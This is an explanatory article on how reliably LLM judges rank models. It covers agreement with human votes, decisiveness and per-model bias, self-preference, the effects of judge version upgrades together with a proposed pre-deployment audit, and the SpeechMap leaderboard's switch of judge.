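Each model then had 500 scores from each judge, and Gera and colleagues tried four ways to combine them. They used the mean, the median and a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer outscored another model's answer to the same prompt. They also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to those wins. On average, the choice of method made no significant difference. The median was often useless, though, because LLM judges kept returning the same few values and many models had identical medians.

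Whether models are ranked by mean score or by a Bradley–Terry fit can matter a lot when a judge gives nearly every answer the same score. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score 18 models' answers to the prompts of AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Ranking the models by mean score gave a Kendall's tau of 0.40 with the human ranking, while a Bradley–Terry fit to the same scores gave 0.73. Presumably a few unusual scores determined the order of the averages, whereas counting wins, as Bradley–Terry does, gives every prompt equal weight.

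In JuStRank, the format mattered nearly as much as the choice of LLM. Tau averaged 0.75 for numeric scores, 0.74 for verbal ones, 0.71 for the anchor format and 0.68 for yes/no. The difference could be much larger for a single LLM. Under Bradley–Terry rankings, Mistral Large's tau was 0.81 with verbal labels and 0.37 with yes/no.

Some of the anchor format's weakness may come from the choice of anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that models at the top or bottom of the human ranking make poor anchors. If nearly all models beat the anchor, or nearly all lose to it, the results do little to separate them.

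The human ranking came from about 300,000 votes on difficult English prompts in Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. It covers 59 of the 63 models.

### How many pairs come out wrong

Qwen2.5 72B with verbal labels had the highest tau, at 0.83. GPT-4o with an anchor reached 0.82, and so did a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. These are the top results from more than 150 combinations of judge, format and aggregation method, so a little of their lead is probably luck.

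If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The share in the opposite order is therefore

(1 − tau) / 2

A judge with a tau of 0.82 orders 9% of model pairs differently from the voters, or roughly 154 of the 1,711 pairs among 59 models. The worst combination, with a tau of 0.36, reversed 32%, or about 545 pairs.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on which pairs are wrong. Swapping the 5th and 40th models does far more harm to a leaderboard than swapping the 30th and 31st. Gera and colleagues don't report errors separately for close pairs, but Gao and colleagues recalculated tau using only pairs with similar Chatbot Arena ratings. They left out pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so that the human votes still showed a clear difference between the two models. Agreement fell sharply for almost all judges. With GPT-4o as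 the judge on AlpacaEval, tau dropped by about 0.25 when the ratings were within roughly 40 points of each other, which means about one more pair in eight was reversed. By the Elo formula, a model with a 40-point lead wins about 56 comparisons in 100.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that this pattern follows from the Bradley–Terry model, and supports the argument with a simulation and two sets of human-rated texts. Close pairs produce most of a judge's inconsistencies but have little effect on overall ranking accuracy, which depends mainly on the pairs that are far apart. This is reassuring for someone sorting 60 models into rough tiers. But a developer comparing two versions of one model has only a close pair, and a tau of 0.82 across a broad field greatly overstates how reliably a judge will rank that pair.

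Bad judges also pick the wrong model when human voters clearly prefer the other. In Han and Kim's data, human votes showed a statistically significant winner in 23 pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the same winner as the voters in 22. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant verdict in 14 and disagreed with the voters in seven of those. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may partly explain this result.

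### Exaggerated gaps and misplaced models

Gera and colleagues compared win rates from LLM judges with those from human voters for 968 pairs of models matched in Chatbot Arena. Many judges gave more extreme win rates than the voters did, a trait the paper calls decisiveness. For example, when humans preferred the stronger model 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B typically preferred it more than 90% of the time.

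To measure it, Gera and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a judge's win rate from the human one. They used the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. When α is 1, the curve is a straight line and the judge matches the voters. Above 1 it becomes S-shaped and pushes win rates away from one half:

| Human win rate | Judge's win rate, α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
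|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The judges' values ran from 0.6, which means narrower gaps than the voters', to 5.5. Llama 3.1 405B with numeric scores had 4.3.

The curve always passes through one half, so decisiveness alone can't change which of two models wins. It can occasionally change a longer ranking, which combines results against many opponents, but the effect seems to be small. With Bradley–Terry rankings, a judge's tau correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs in which the judge picked the right winner, but at only −0.19 with the squared distance between the judge's win rates and the human ones. A judge can therefore get the size of nearly every gap wrong and still rank well. Larger gaps can even help, because they take fewer prompts to detect.

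It isn't clear why judges are so decisive. Human voters have different tastes, which pulls their combined win rates towards one half, while a single judge applies the same taste to every comparison. Judges may also respond to stylistic cues that strong models share.

The second trait is bias towards or against particular models. For each judge and model, Gera and colleagues took

bias(A, j) = average over opponents B of [judge j's win rate for A over B − the win rate that the curve predicts from human votes]

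This is the judge-by-model interaction, measured in win rates and with decisiveness removed. The standard deviation of a judge's biases across models ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 for the 48 judges, and was about 0.08 for the best rankers. So even with a good judge, a typical model gains or loses around 8 percentage points of win rate that the human votes don't support. Sampling error is probably only a small part of that, since each model took part in about 3,800 of the votes on average and using 500 prompts adds an error of a few points at most.

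A bias that large can move a model many places in the ranking. GPT-4-0613 is 27th by human votes, but its median rank among the judges is 38th. Judges made the opposite error with Athene-70B, a fine-tuned Llama model, which many of them put first. Most of the judges shared both biases, so averaging their rankings wouldn't have corrected the biases, and comparing the judges with each other wouldn't have revealed them.

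Across the 48 judges, ranking quality (tau) had a correlation of 0.55 with decisiveness and −0.56 with bias. The two traits were almost unrelated (−0.07), so together they account for a little under 60% of the variation in tau. Making a judge more decisive wouldn't necessarily improve its rankings, because random mistakes pull win rates towards one half, and low decisiveness may just be a sign of a noisy judge.

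### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is an obvious possible cause of a judge's bias towards particular models. JuStRank contains 20 cases in which a judge scored answers from its own underlying LLM. The judge favoured that LLM in half of them and was biased against it in the other half, and only four of the favourable biases were statistically significant. The format mattered here too, as Llama 3 70B favoured its own answers by 15 percentage points with verbal labels but not at all in the yes/no format.

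A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) accounts for this with expert human ratings of nine LLMs' answers to almost 600 prompts, and a regression that allows for some judges being harsher than others. It found that judges tended to favour their own answers and those from models in the same family.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, ran a larger test without human ratings. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer on a 10-point scale, and two answers to the same prompt counted as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equally good ones, judging each pair in both orders. They counted how often the model chose its own answer in both orders,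 and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer in the pair was its own.

Seventeen of the 20 models were significantly biased when judging their own answers, nine of them against themselves. LongCat-Flash-Chat favored itself most, choosing its own answer in 74% of pairs, 31 percentage points above its baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, 23 points below its baseline of 42%. The average difference across all 20 models was only +2 points, so judges don't generally favor their own answers, although some do so strongly.

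The exact numbers may not be reliable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, about twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal in quality. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, agreement with human experts about which pairs were equal was 80%. Seven of the 20 models also did poorly as judges in general, and four of those seven were close to guessing even when one answer was clearly better.

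The baseline also fails to correct for a judge that favours long answers and writes them itself. Such a judge will choose its own answers more often, even if it doesn't favour them for being its own, and subtracting its behaviour on other models' answers doesn't remove this effect. The reason hardly matters for a ranking, because the model gets an undeserved advantage from that judge either way.

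Asking four models with strong self-preference to pick a winner on each of five criteria, then taking the majority, reduced their bias by 31.5% on average. Most of that reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%.

Han and Kim's data show how poorly a judge's maker predicts its biases. The table gives the difference between the judge's score for each developer's models and the voters' score, in percentage points, with a tie counting as half a win:

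| Judge | Anthropic models | Google models | OpenAI models | Mistral models | Alibaba models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

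Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favour their own developer's models, but Haiku marks its developer's models down. The largest bias in the table is that of an OpenAI judge towards Anthropic's models, so excluding judges made by a competitor in the ranking would miss much of the interaction. The biases also change models' positions on the leaderboard. Human votes put Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth.

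### Choosing a judge by its agreement with people

Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with people on individual answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, examined this practice with 21 judges, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human verdicts 79% to 85% of the time. Norman and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

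kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51, which is 33.8 to 41.3 points below the raw figures.

Chance can't account for all of that gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one in three, since a verdict can be A, B or a tie. Correcting for that would lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement from 0.849 to about 0.77, but its kappa, the highest of any judge, was 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Raw agreement leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, and judges and people often disagree about what counts as a tie.

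A low kappa also doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is worse than a person. Yang and colleagues cite figures showing that people agree with each other 81–82% of the time on MT-Bench, about the same as the judges' raw agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), whose task leaves less room for taste, found an average kappa of 0.80 between human annotators on its 1,994 items. A judge's kappa is therefore only meaningful when compared with the human figure for the same task.

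A judge that ranks high on one benchmark may rank low on another. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise correct answers. (The abstract gives the largest move as 14 places, but the full results show this one as 15.) Eleven judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. Some of this movement is due to close scores on MT-Bench, where neighbouring judges differed in kappa by only 0.006 on average. But Llama's kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, so close scores alone don't explain its drop.

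These are rankings of judges, and the study didn't test how well the judges rank models. A judge's agreement on single answers doesn't reliably predict that, because random errors lower agreement but mostly average out in a ranking. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 with individual votes, but its ranking of models had a tau of 0.89 with the voters' ranking. Gera and colleagues found that the best judges on RewardBench, a test of individual comparisons, weren't always the best at ranking models. A developer who wants a ranking should therefore test the judge on a ranking, ideally of models as closely matched as the ones it will compare.

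### What if the voters are wrong?

All of this treats human votes as the truth, and there are several reasons to doubt them. The simplest is that votes are noisy, since each is one person's opinion of one pair of answers. The noise averages out in a large sample, and Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, has collected more than 82 million votes. JuStRank also has a mismatch in prompts, because the judges scored answers to Arena Hard prompts while people voted on answers to other, similar prompts.

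If most voters prefer a confident tone or attractive formatting, collecting more votes measures that preference more precisely but doesn't average it out. Han and Kim found that Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite did. This may be because the larger models put more weight on correctness and less on presentation, but the study didn't test that explanation. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Arena's own team, in which twelve judges assessed 1,460 pairs of answers. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

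A platform's practices can also distort its ranking. In a study covered by The Decoder, a team led by Cohere, itself an AI developer, argued that Arena's practices favour larger US companies. Arena disputed parts of the study and objected that one claimed gain came from an experiment on Arena Hard, which used an LLM judge instead of human votes.

Errors in the votes can't explain the differences between judges, though. Any such error is the same for every judge, so it cancels when two judges are compared, just as a judge's severity cancels when two models are compared. In the table above, Luna is 35.5 points more favourable to Anthropic's models than Flash-Lite is, and that would be true whatever the voters had chosen. At least one of the two judges must be badly wrong about those models. The votes are needed to decide which one, and their errors matter most when the judges all lean the same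 way. Most judges in JuStRank marked down GPT-4-0613, and every judge in Han and Kim's study rated the Mistral and Alibaba models lower than voters did. Either the judges or the voters may share a bias, and finding out which requires a different reference, such as answers that experts have checked for correctness.

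## Replacing a judge with its next version

Developers often change judges just because a newer version has come out. One such change moved Sunkavalli's essay scores by 133 points out of 1000, but those judges ran on a commercial service, which may have changed in other ways too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by using open-weight judges and keeping their files fixed. They had the old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals with the same prompt.

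One upgrade mainly raised the scores, another changed the proposals' ranking, and the third produced a judge that gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Adjusting the old scores corrects only for the first change.

The upgrades were Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 (both 27 billion parameters), Gemma 3 to 4 (27 and 31 billion) and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 (both 24 billion). The proposals originally come from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments, but not the results, from machine-learning conference papers. *SoundnessBench* kept papers whose reviewers roughly agreed about soundness and dropped those with middling scores. If Zhang and Yang's proposals went through the same filter, they are probably easier to rank than an ordinary set.

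Zhang and Yang used 348 proposals. An anchor set of 48 contained 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals, and most of the other results come from a wider pool of 220. They preregistered the main tests in six stages, but chose the thresholds for their audit after seeing much of the data.

### Three ways an upgrade can change scores

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a simple formula:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

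Each z is the judge's assessment of the proposal on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is an offset, and g is a rising curve that turns the total into a score. An upgrade can change the offset, the weights or the curve. Here is an invented example in which the old judge gives soundness a weight of 0.7 and novelty 0.3:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Offset raised by 1 | Weights changed to 0.4 and 0.6 | Curve flattened |
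|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 7 |
| Q | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 7 |
| R | 8 | 1 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 7 |

Raising the offset changes the judge's severity. All three scores go up by a point, their order stays the same, and subtracting a point restores the old scores.

With the new weights, Q overtakes P, and Q and R, which used to tie, are 3 points apart. No formula can calculate the new scores from the old scores alone, because it would give Q and R the same result.

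The judge compresses its scale so severely that the totals fall very close to 7 and rounding removes the differences between them. No later adjustment can recover those differences.

A conversion from old scores to new ones exists whenever the new weights are the old ones multiplied by some positive number c. Undo the old curve and offset to recover the weighted total, multiply it by c, and apply the new offset and curve:

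new score = g_new(c × (g_old⁻¹(old score) − b_old) + b_new)

Each step preserves the order. If the weights are not proportional, some changes to a proposal leave the old judge's score the same but change the new judge's. R has 3 more points for soundness than Q and 7 fewer for novelty. Under the old weights these differences cancel exactly (0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7), but under the new ones R scores 3 points lower. If R were very slightly sounder, the old judge would score it above Q, while the new judge would still score it below. Any sufficiently varied set of proposals will contain reversed pairs like this.

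The formula assumes that both versions assess each criterion identically and differ only in how they combine the results, which is probably too simple. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the reasons that the old and new versions wrote. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, the reasons were essentially the same for 46% with Qwen, 19% with Gemma and 16% with Mistral. In the rest, the new version usually found different defects. Finding different defects can also reverse pairs, so the three types of failure remain useful even if the weights aren't the cause.

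### What happened to the three judges

The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the judges' scores, with 95% intervals. A positive shift means the newer version gave higher scores. The last column is the gap between a version's scores for clean and flawed anchors, also in SDs.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Clean–flawed gap, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.31 (+0.15 to +0.49) | +0.33 (+0.24 to +0.43) | 1.88, 3.17 |
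| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.30 (−0.61 to −0.01) | −0.11 (−0.26 to +0.03) | 1.00, 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.65 (+0.34 to +0.96) | +0.45 (+0.29 to +0.62) | 0.73, 0.24 |

Zhang and Yang tested the assumption that newer judges are harsher, and found that the newer versions of two of the three judges were more lenient. In the simplest case, Qwen's scores rose by about half a point on both sets of proposals, and it became better at distinguishing clean proposals from flawed ones.

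Gemma became stricter on the anchors, but the shift was no longer significant once Zhang and Yang corrected for the number of tests. On the wider pool, the average shift was too small to distinguish from zero, because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Compared with the old version, Gemma 4 scored the third of proposals that human reviewers liked least 0.80 SD lower, the middle third 0.20 SD higher and the top third 0.43 SD higher.

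Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign that the order changed, but a judge that stretched its scale without changing the order would also mark weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. Gemma 3 had put every anchor between 6 and 8, which left room for such a stretch. Comparing the two versions' rankings gives better evidence of a change in order. The new order may also be an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

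Mistral's average rose too, but that hardly matters when 93% of the scores are identical. Oddly, the new version could still analyse the proposals, but its scores no longer reflected its analysis. It wrote specific reasons for each score, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors (8.75 on average) than in the clean ones (8.0). The old version had found more in the clean ones.

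A developer would not have expected this from the release notes. The model card, as reproduced in Red Hat AI's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, describes version 3.2 as a "minor update" that improves three named abilities and should match or slightly improve on 3.1 elsewhere.

The prompt was part of the problem. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning raised the SD of the new version's anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still below the old version's 0.94. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. The failure also depended on the task. On 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with a bug, the same upgrade made Mistral 0.79 SD more lenient, but the most common score made up only 31% of scores and the judge still separated good code from bad. Testing the new version only on code would therefore have missed the failure on proposals.

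Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, might recover some of the lost detail. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Both answers get a 7 if only the most likely score counts, but their averages are 7.4 and 6.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes scoring answers this way. Zhang and Yang didn't try it on Mistral, and it would help only if the probabilities still differed between proposals.

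### How much of the reshuffling is noise?

If a research team funded the top 30% of proposals by score, upgrading the judge would replace 37% of the funded proposals with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Picking 30% at random each time would replace 70% on average.

Some of this turnover would happen without an upgrade, because a judge rarely gives the same scores twice. Girrbach and colleagues had judges rate each answer ten times and found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that answer. Zhang and Yang had each version score the whole pool again to measure this noise.

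| Upgrade | Top 30% replaced by the upgrade | Replaced when one version scores twice (old, new) | Excess turnover from the upgrade | Tau between versions | Tau of one version with itself (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 37% | 24%, 29% | 12 points | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Gemma | 39% | 24%, 11% | 35 points | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral | 59% | 38%, 3% | 14 points | 0.19 | 0.34, 0.76 |

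Subtracting the baselines from the first column doesn't reproduce the excess, because the excess comes from a later calculation that included the repeated scores and in which total turnover was between 34% and 52%.

Most of the turnover in Qwen's ranking is noise. Its two versions agree with each other almost as well as each agrees with itself, which is consistent with a change in severity that left the order mostly intact. Gemma's reordering is real. Its turnover exceeds the noise level by 35 points, and the tau between its two versions is well below the tau of either version with itself.

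The Mistral figures are misleading. The old version was so noisy that scoring the pool twice replaced 38% of the selection. The new version replaced only 3%, because nearly all proposals tied and a fixed tie-breaking rule picked the same ones each time. A check on consistency alone would therefore have favoured the new version, even though it was the broken judge.

Switching to a judge from a different family was usually more disruptive. Across the 12 cross-family pairs, the median tau was 0.30 and turnover ranged from 40% to 77%.

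The change in a proposal's score from one Gemma version to the other had an SD of 1.33 points. As with the essays, averaging would shrink that SD, in this case to 0.06 points over 500 answers, unless the changes depend on which model wrote the answer.

Gemma gives some reason to worry about that. Features such as a proposal's length, subfield and reviewer scores predicted 46% of the variance in how its score changed, with longer proposals gaining relative to shorter ones. Length itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When Zhang and Yang had a language model shorten the 24 proposals with the most unusual changes by about 30%, the gap between the two Gemma versions' scores barely changed. But if the new judge rewards something that tends to come with length, a model whose answers have more of it will rise after the upgrade. The study didn't rank models, so it can't show how often this happens.

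### Did the versions just know different facts?

A newer model is usually trained on more recent data, so it might score a proposal differently because it has more information about the subject. If so, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together.

Zhang and Yang tested this on 80 proposals with the Qwen judges and 48 with the Gemma judges. Phi-4, a model from another company, extracted five or six neutral facts from each proposal, such as which datasets the experiments would use. Both versions of the judge then scored the proposal with this list attached. In the placebo arm, they scored it with a similar list about the general research area that contained no information about the proposal itself.

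| Information given to both versions | Qwen shift (SD) | Gemma shift (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | +0.32 | −0.26 |
| Rubric and real facts | +0.24 | −0.23 |
| Rubric and placebo facts | +0.15 | −0.15 |

Across both judges, the real facts narrowed the gap by 0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. The placebo facts narrowed it slightly more, so the small effect probably comes from adding any list to the prompt rather than from the knowledge in it.

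The test covers only some kinds of knowledge. The lists mentioned about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers had identified, by a rough word-matching measure, so a version better at recognising those weaknesses would have kept its advantage. Zhang and Yang also gave both versions a list of the proposal's actual defects. This seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen, but the combined result for Qwen and Gemma was inconclusive, and a follow-up with Mistral found no effect.

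The new Qwen may also have memorised some of the original papers. It could identify 29% of them, up from 12% for the old version. The upgrade raised scores by 0.16 SD more for the papers the new version identified than for the rest. But those papers were also older and better rated by reviewers, so memorisation may not explain the difference.

### Why rescaling repairs the average but not the order

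The obvious way to keep old scores usable is to convert them to the new judge's scale. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line on 24 anchors:

new score ≈ slope × old score + constant

The line had to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals, and it failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen it overshot, turning a gap of 0.18 SD into one of 0.20 SD in the opposite direction. For Gemma it turned a gap of 0.06 SD into one of 0.74 SD. Gemma 3's anchor scores spanned only two points, too narrow a range to estimate a slope reliably, and the fitted slope of 2.5 exaggerated every difference outside that range.

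Choosing more representative proposals fixed this for Qwen but not for Gemma. With 80 proposals from the wider pool, the line typically removed 81% of the average gap for Qwen and 25% for Gemma. For Gemma, it met the two-thirds requirement in only 23% of random draws.

Converting the old scores so that their average exactly matches the new judge's would still not reproduce the new judge's ranking. Any conversion that gives higher new scores to higher old scores keeps the proposals in the old judge's order. If the old judge scored P above Q and the new judge scores Q higher, the converted scores still put P first. The only way to find out which pairs the new judge reverses is to have it score the proposals.

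Conversion didn't make individual scores much easier to predict either. Without conversion, old Qwen scores differed from the new ones by 0.83 points on average, and the best conversion based on 40 anchors reduced this to 0.81. For Gemma, the average difference was 1.01 points, and all five conversions increased it.

Zhang and Yang conclude that the upgrades changed each proposal's score in ways that no common formula can capture. The evidence is much stronger for Gemma than for Qwen. When they measured each proposal's change in score twice, with independent runs, the two measurements correlated at 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen. Most of the variation in Qwen's changes was therefore noise, which no formula could have predicted. A developer with an upgrade like Qwen's can reasonably adjust for the average change and use repeated calls to reduce the noise.

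### An audit with about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang turn the three failures into a test to run before a new judge goes into use:

1. Collect anchors of the kind the judge will score, including some known to be sound and some known to be flawed. Have both versions score each one, preferably several times.
2. Check the resolution. If the new version gives more than half the anchors the same score, or separates clean from flawed ones by less than 0.30 SD, withhold it.
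3. Check the order. If tau between the versions is lower than each version's tau with itself, rescore the old material with the new judge or stay with the old one.
4. Check the origin. If more than 10% of anchors end up on the other side of the pass mark, which was 6 in this study, use the anchors to calibrate old scores to the new scale.

The sequence matters because calibration is useless if the new judge ranks the proposals in a different order, as is rescoring if it can't tell them apart.

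They then tried the audit on two commercial upgrades that had not been used to set the thresholds. In each test, both versions scored each of the 48 anchors three times, for a total of 288 calls.

| | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Shift (SD) | −0.45 | +0.42 |
| Clean–flawed gap, old and new | 3.52, 3.11 | 1.78, 2.12 |
| Anchors that crossed the pass mark | 12.5% | 16.7% |
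| Recommended action | Calibrate | Calibrate |

For the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang checked the recommendation on the 220 proposals in the wider pool. The shift there was larger, at −0.73 SD, and 33% of proposals crossed the pass mark. Calibrating with the anchors reduced that to 19%. It didn't change which proposals made the top 30%, because a conversion that preserves order can't change the ranking. They didn't repeat this check for DeepSeek.

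The commercial tests left out the third step, which would have changed the result for GPT. On the anchors, the tau between its versions was 0.85, lower than either version's tau with itself (0.89 and 0.92). Under the published rule, this is a change of order, so the developer should rescore instead of calibrating. Qwen fails the same step, although Zhang and Yang classify its upgrade as mainly a change of origin. Because the rule has no margin, any real difference between two versions will trigger it once the anchor set is large enough. To be useful, the rule must specify the smallest drop in tau that would matter for the ranking in question.

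Some of the other thresholds are fragile too. The 12.5% for GPT is 6 of 48 anchors, and the audit wouldn't have recommended calibration if it had been 4. Mistral's clean–flawed gap of 0.24 was so close to the limit of 0.30 that resampled anchor sets triggered the warning only 51% of the time. The share of identical scores was a far more reliable sign, since it was 90% of the anchors and the limit was 50%.

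For judges that work normally, 24 anchors gave nearly the same verdicts as 48, as long as clean and flawed examples were both well represented. The anchors were less accurate for the average shift. They made Gemma's shift look almost three times as large as it was on the wider pool, and GPT's little more than half as large. The audit also applies only to the type of material in the anchor set. Fixed anchors can't reveal errors that a judge makes only on newer models' answers, a limit that *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examines in detail.

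### What accuracy on pairwise choices can miss

A more common way to evaluate a new judge is to count how often it picks the better of two answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did this for four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. They compared each judge with the next in its series, making six comparisons on each of three datasets and 18 in total. The datasets contain answer pairs with known preferences: LLMBar (419 deliberately tricky pairs), PandaLM (894) and a sample from Chatbot Arena (1,997).

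They compared neighbouring judges with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one judge was right and the other wrong. If neither judge is better, each should be right in about half of these. After correction for the number of tests, only two of the 18 results were significant, both for the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen judge was no more accurate than the smallest (77% against 78%).

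No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. This doesn't show that those judges were interchangeable, partly because the tests could easily miss a small improvement. On LLMBar, 2.2 points is about nine pairs, too few for statistical significance even if the two judges disagree on only one pair in twenty.

A new judge can also be as accurate as the old one but get different pairs wrong. If each is right on 80% of pairs and their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on 40%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found a similar pattern in models that answer questions rather than judge answers. The newer version was better on average in all five of their main comparisons, but each time it failed between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 programming problems that its predecessor had solved.

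For a ranking, it matters whether a judge's mistakes favour a particular model. Suppose the old and new judges are both 80% accurate, and model A deserves to win 50 of 100 comparisons. If half of the old judge's 20 mistakes favour A and half go against it, A still ends up with 50 wins. But if all 20 of the new judge's mistakes favour A, it ends up with 70.

Yang, Hou and Yang's bias tests suggest how this could happen. By their measure, the tendency to prefer an answer padded with empty text was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Replacing that Qwen judge with a MiniMax judge would remove much of a long-winded model's advantage but might barely affect other models.

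Pairwise accuracy can also hide a loss of resolution in a judge's scores. A judge that has to choose between two answers can't give both a 7, so a version like Mistral 3.2 might still pick winners well. A developer who uses the judge for scoring therefore has to test its scores directly.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes fall on pairs of similar quality or on pairs of very unequal quality. The judges in Brocai and Becker's simulation all agreed with the human choice exactly 60% of the time, but differed in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that made more of their mistakes on very unequal pairs produced worse rankings, even though they made correspondingly fewer mistakes on close pairs.

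The same pattern appeared when six real judges compared school texts and student essays. Brocai and Becker measured how often each judge kept its verdict when the two texts swapped places. On pairs far apart in quality, this consistency had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the judge's overall ranking. On close pairs, the correlation was 0.25 and not significant. These figures are rough because they come from only 12 combinations of judge and dataset. But a new version of a judge that gains two points of accuracy on close pairs and loses two on pairs far apart will look unchanged in a test like Yang, Hou and Yang's, and may produce a worse ranking.

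## Public leaderboards scored by more than one judge

Providers withdraw old models and release cheaper ones, so a live leaderboard eventually has to change its judge. Few maintainers publish enough detail to show how the change affected their rankings. In the cases that can be checked, the offset between judges is a poor predictor of how much the order changes. The best-documented switch had an offset of only a seventh of a point out of 100, yet it changed one model's score by more than ten points.

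### SpeechMap's new judge

SpeechMap tests whether language models will write contentious speech on request. A judge labels each answer as complete, evasive or a denial, and a model's main score is the percentage of its answers labelled complete. For a long time the judge was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The maintainers replaced it with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning turned off, mainly to save money. Judging took about a third of their spending, and the switch cut the cost of judging each model from $9.91 to $0.66.

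Before choosing a judge, the maintainers gave several candidates a test set of answers that GPT-4o had already labelled, 100 from each category. Most candidates agreed with GPT-4o on slightly under 80% of the answers. The maintainers then reviewed 60 answers on which the candidates broadly disagreed with GPT-4o, and changed some of the labels. Every candidate's accuracy rose. The maintainers point out that this is unsurprising, because the changes moved the labels towards the candidates' consensus. The review can't have caught mistakes that GPT-4o and the candidates share.

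Grok then relabelled the whole archive of 569,000 answers from 269 models, so the leaderboard doesn't mix labels from two judges. At $0.66 per model, the relabelling comes to less than $180. The maintainers kept the old labels, so the two judges are easy to compare.

Grok changed about 5% of GPT-4o's labels. That is much less disagreement than on the test set, partly because the archive contains fewer hard cases. Evasive answers make up only 7% of the archive, and Grok changed about a third of GPT-4o's "evasive" labels but only 3% of the others.

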